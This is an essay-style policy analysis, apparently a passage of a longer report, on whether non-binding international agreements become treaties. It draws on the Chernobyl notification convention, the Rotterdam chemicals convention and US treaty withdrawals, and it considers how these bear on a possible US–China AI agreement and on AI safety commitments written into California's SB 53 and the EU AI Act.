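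MIRI proposes starting with steps that need no treaty. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. Then they would open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance and make voluntary commitments. Binding limits would come only after joint tests of verification. Even advocates of the strictest treaty therefore expect to reach it through non-binding agreements, and the incident channel announced in September resembles part of MIRI's second stage. The later stages may not follow, since the early ones require much less of both countries.

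They acknowledge that the political will is missing, but say this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't". A frightening accident could change governments' minds quickly, but it is not a dependable route to a treaty, because it could also lead each government to seize control of its own AI companies and speed up AI development.

The hardest objection to answer is that some countries may not join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They expect that the United States and China could persuade almost every other country to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and security benefits, and by imposing sanctions if necessary. This is plausible for most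 countries, but it assumes that the United States and China have already agreed.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. China could then end American restrictions by accepting limits that also applied to the United States, which would give those restrictions a purpose they currently lack. A common ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP might satisfy China's demand for equality, but that equality would end the United States' lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks. Threats could also persuade China to build its own chip industry faster, which would weaken both the threats and the verification.

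Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Inspections can replace trust about what the other side is doing, but they can't make a government want an agreement. A MIRI researcher addressed this problem in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He conceded that AI promises far more profit than nuclear weapons did, but replied that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. That argument works only on governments that doubt they could control a superintelligence they built, and a draft treaty can't persuade the others.

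## What becomes of informal agreements over time

MIRI's plan to reach a binding treaty through informal steps relies on the common belief that soft law prepares the way for binding law. Some critics think a voluntary text can instead replace a treaty that governments might otherwise have signed. Others expect governments to drop informal agreements as soon as they become inconvenient. Each of these outcomes has occurred, but the evidence is uneven.

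### A treaty six months after Chernobyl

In the early 1980s the United States tried to persuade other governments to negotiate a treaty on nuclear emergencies. According to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, many governments thought a treaty would intrude on national responsibilities. Some were content with voluntary guidelines from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

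The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) suggested only that neighbouring countries arrange to tell each other about any radioactive release that might cross their border and "could be of radiological safety significance". They listed what to report, such as the time and nature of the accident, the weather, radiation measurements and any steps to protect the public.

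On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not officially inform the IAEA for two days, by which time radiation had spread over much of Europe. GAO thought the Soviet failure to follow the guidelines had strengthened the case for a treaty. An IAEA official told GAO that the Soviets had not actively helped draft the guidelines, although the Soviet Union is listed among the 19 countries that took part in the meetings.

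The IAEA's board called for a notification treaty on 21 May. Experts from 62 countries drafted it and a second treaty, on emergency assistance, between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September. The notification treaty needed the consent of only three countries and entered into force on 27 October.

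The drafters reused much of the guidelines. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) contains the same phrase about radiological safety significance and a similar list of information to report. It goes further by requiring a country to notify every state that the release may affect, not just its neighbours. The guidelines probably explain why drafting took only four weeks, but governments wanted a treaty because of the accident.

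The text lost some precision as it became binding. The guidelines had proposed that a country warn its neighbour when a plant's emergency plan required the plant to alert the local authorities and the emergency zone crossed the border. The treaty has no such trigger, and France and Italy worried that the country where the accident happened could decide for itself whether a release was significant. The US State Department replied that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations from poor data, and that defining "significant" could discourage prompt reports.

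In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source and gave no notice under the treaty. The amounts were too small to harm people in other countries, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report them.

The binding part of the treaty doesn't cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, because the nuclear powers didn't want to have to disclose military secrets. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents but don't have to. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the five recognised nuclear powers had promised to do so voluntarily.

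### Reactor safety took longer

After Chernobyl, Austria, Finland and West Germany also wanted binding reactor safety standards and inspections. The IAEA already published voluntary standards, but in a 1983 survey of 62 countries with nuclear power plants or plans for them, only nine had officially endorsed the standards or made them a legal requirement. Three of those nine had no operating plants.

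The United States and many other countries opposed binding standards. They argued that these would infringe national sovereignty, cost a lot and bring doubtful benefits. American officials also feared that governments would settle on the "lowest common denominator". The standards were still voluntary five years after the accident, according to GAO's later report of the same title, *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991). Governments adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. It is binding, but its duties are general, and members review one another's reports instead of sending inspectors.

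Cost is the most likely reason for the difference. A notification treaty costs a government very little until it has an accident to report, while binding safety standards could have forced some governments to rebuild or close reactors immediately.

### Trade in hazardous chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Hough says the disaster inspired a voluntary code on pesticides from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). In 1989 the FAO and the UN Environment Programme added a procedure called prior informed consent, in which governments receive a document on the risks of each listed chemical and decide whether to allow imports of it. Exporting countries are supposed to respect their decisions.

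Governments at the 1992 Rio summit called for a binding version of the voluntary procedure on trade in hazardous chemicals by 2000. Negotiations ran from March 1996 to March 1998, and governments adopted the treaty in Rotterdam that September. According to the FAO, the treaty included all 27 chemicals on the voluntary list. No new disaster forced governments to act, but they had a working procedure to copy.

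The Rotterdam Convention needed 50 ratifications and did not enter into force until 24 February 2004. Until then, governments followed its procedure voluntarily. According to the convention's secretariat, more than 170 countries named officials to run the procedure during this period. Participants also identified 15 more chemicals to add.

*Information in International Environmental Governance* (Krueger, 2000) found that the legally binding procedure had made the exchange of information clearer and more transparent than the 1989 version. But the treaty was not yet binding in 2000, so any improvement by then must have come from better rules that governments were following voluntarily, perhaps partly because they expected the rules to become binding.

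The list also became harder to extend once the procedure was binding. A group of experts had chosen the chemicals for the voluntary procedure, but under the treaty every party has to agree to each addition. The treaty's own experts recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, which would not ban the substance, but since 2006 a small group of countries, including exporters such as Russia and Kazakhstan, has blocked the listing.

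The IAEA's recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft are another example of a voluntary text that became a treaty. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* recounts that the agency issued them in 1972 and that governments agreed a treaty on the subject in 1979, which did not enter into force until 1987.

### Which AI promises became law

Parts of the companies' White House and Seoul commitments now have counterparts in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, and in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

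| Company promise | EU | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | The Act requires it | Developers must publish their methods and a summary of the results |
| Publish a safety framework | Under the code, it goes to the AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary | Developers must publish it and follow it |
| Protect model weights | The Act requires adequate cybersecurity | Developers must describe their measures |
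| Label AI-generated images and audio | The Act requires it | Not covered, but another state law deals with it |
| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | In the code only | No such duty |

The link between the promises and the law is clearest in California. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some did not report enough. The law made the practice compulsory for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

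California's law requires a company to follow whatever it has written in its own framework. The company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could keep the clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a competitor relaxes its own.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. His main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. As after Chernobyl, lawmakers found it easier to require disclosure than to restrict conduct.

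The voluntary commitments contributed less to the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament had voted for duties on the developers of general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the White House announced its first commitments. The commitments had more influence on the details. Under the EU's code, published in July 2025, companies that sign must have a safety framework much like the one companies had promised in Seoul, and must not proceed if a model's systemic risks are unacceptable. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the Act applies either way. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

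### Whether soft law can prevent binding law

Shaffer and Pollack expect governments to use non-binding texts against treaties mainly where powerful states disagree and several organisations deal with the same subject. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over food.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, writes voluntary food standards. For decades its meetings attracted mostly food specialists. In 1995 a new WTO agreement gave these standards legal weight, because a country that followed them would be presumed to comply with trade law. That same year the United States forced a vote on standards for five growth hormones used in cattle and won 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. It then brought a WTO complaint against the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones.

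Governments responded by sending more diplomats and trade officials to Codex meetings. One committee had 10 such delegates in 1992 and 41 in 2001. Bargaining often replaced technical discussion, and talks on genetically modified food deadlocked. This is good evidence that a link to binding law can damage an informal forum, but it doesn't show that soft law displaced a treaty.

The EU tried to use softer rules against the WTO. It promoted a more cautious approach to genetically modified food in Codex and in a separate biosafety treaty, but a WTO panel still ruled against it in 2006. It also supported a 2001 declaration on cultural diversity, which governments followed with a convention in 2005. China cited the declaration in defending its restrictions on foreign books and films, but lost at the WTO in 2009. These rival texts had little success against a treaty with a working court, but they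 may do better where courts rarely rule. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) argue that non-binding statements have obscured older binding rules on nuclear weapons and the use of force.

There is better evidence that soft law can reduce the pressure for a new treaty. The guidelines on nuclear emergencies gave reluctant governments an alternative to the treaty that the United States wanted, and only the Chernobyl accident changed their minds. But GAO's account doesn't prove that those governments would have signed a treaty without the guidelines.

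In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed voluntary Guiding Principles on business and human rights. In 2014, Ecuador and South Africa proposed negotiating a binding treaty. The United States opposed the negotiations, partly because it thought they would undermine the principles, and voted against the proposal along with the council's EU members. The proposal passed 20 to 14, but more than a decade of talks has not produced a treaty. The US and European governments had other reasons to oppose a treaty that could burden their companies, so the principles may have served more to justify their opposition than to cause it. France and the EU later wrote parts of the principles into their laws, although the EU has since narrowed its own.

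The best-documented attempt to replace binding AI rules with soft law mostly failed. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The final Act contains binding duties as well as the code of practice. In the United States, Congress hasn't passed a general law on frontier models, and the companies' promises may have made one seem less urgent. But Congress has also failed to pass a general privacy law after decades of debate, so the promises may not be the reason.

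### Leaving an informal agreement

The Network for Greening the Financial System brings together central banks and supervisors to work on climate risks. The US Federal Reserve joined in December 2020 and praised it as a place to exchange ideas (AFP, *US Fed withdraws from global climate change initiative*, 2025). On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that it had left because the network's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. Its board had voted 5–0 to leave, with two abstentions (Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation left four days later (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve and FDIC Withdraw From the Network*).

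The Federal Reserve's explanation for leaving the NGFS may be sincere, but the timing suggests politics also played a part. The network had 144 members the month before the withdrawal and continued without the Federal Reserve. According to Sustainable Investor's *US Federal Reserve Withdraws From NGFS*, the network pointed out that the Federal Reserve had not led any of its work.

Meanwhile, climate risk supervision became enforceable in the euro area. In November 2025 the ECB penalized the Spanish bank Abanca €187,650 for taking too long to assess its climate risks. One country's exit from an informal network therefore doesn't end the work where supervisors have turned it into binding requirements.

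Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement is a useful comparison because it involved the same country, subject and month. The treaty requires a year's notice, so the United States remained a party until 27 January 2026. The notice period gave other governments time to prepare but did not prevent the withdrawal.

| Commitment | Binding? | How it ended | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks' climate network | No | Federal Reserve left, January 2025 | None |
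| US executive order on AI | Yes, at home | Trump revoked it, January 2025 | None |
| Paris climate agreement | Yes | United States gave notice, January 2025 | 1 year |
| INF Treaty | Yes | United States gave notice, February 2019 | 6 months |
| New START | Yes | Expired, February 2026 | Date fixed in 2021 |

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a 1950 defence production law to make companies report their largest training runs and safety test results, so it was not really soft law. Congress had not voted on the order, so President Trump could revoke it alone, and he did so on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to require regular reporting but never finished it. The voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with the government in August 2024 survived the change of president, and the companies later renegotiated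 them. These informal agreements outlasted the binding order, probably because the new administration also wanted to test models.

### When treaties end

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The treaty ended in August 2019 after six months' notice. Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did. In August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

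New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 it offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me".

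But the United States had not responded by the time New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The next day, an American official said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union respected the SALT II limits without a treaty in force because each still wanted the other restrained. In 2026 the United States would not commit to limits even informally, partly because it wanted them to cover China too. The governments' interests explain both outcomes better than the legal form does.

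These cases don't show how often each kind of agreement ends. The law professor Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, a small percentage of all ratifications. Nobody has a similar count for informal agreements, and it would be hard to make one because a government can stop acting on a declaration without telling anyone.

### Which texts hardened

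The accident guidelines and the chemicals procedure had two advantages. They were detailed enough for negotiators to copy, and governments could follow them mainly by sharing information. SB 53 fits the same pattern, since companies had already written safety frameworks, which the law then required them to publish and follow.

Promises to restrict an activity have also become binding, but usually where someone already had the power to make them law. Bank supervisors could write the Basel standards into national rules, and the EU could legislate on pollution in the North Sea. Outside the EU, few authorities have comparable power over frontier AI developers, so the promise to stop unsafe development is less likely to become binding.

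The commitments that ended quickly depended on the continued approval of a single board or president. A treaty slows withdrawal, and a statute requires a president to persuade the legislature as well. The testing agreements survived without either, but they would probably be vulnerable if a future administration or the companies lost interest.

On this evidence, incident reporting is one of the better candidates for a binding agreement on AI. The Paris signatories have so far agreed only to explore the idea. If they wrote detailed voluntary rules now, negotiators could use them after a serious accident, as negotiators did after Chernobyl in 1986. The rules would need to settle who decides that an incident is serious enough to report, which the 1986 negotiators left open.
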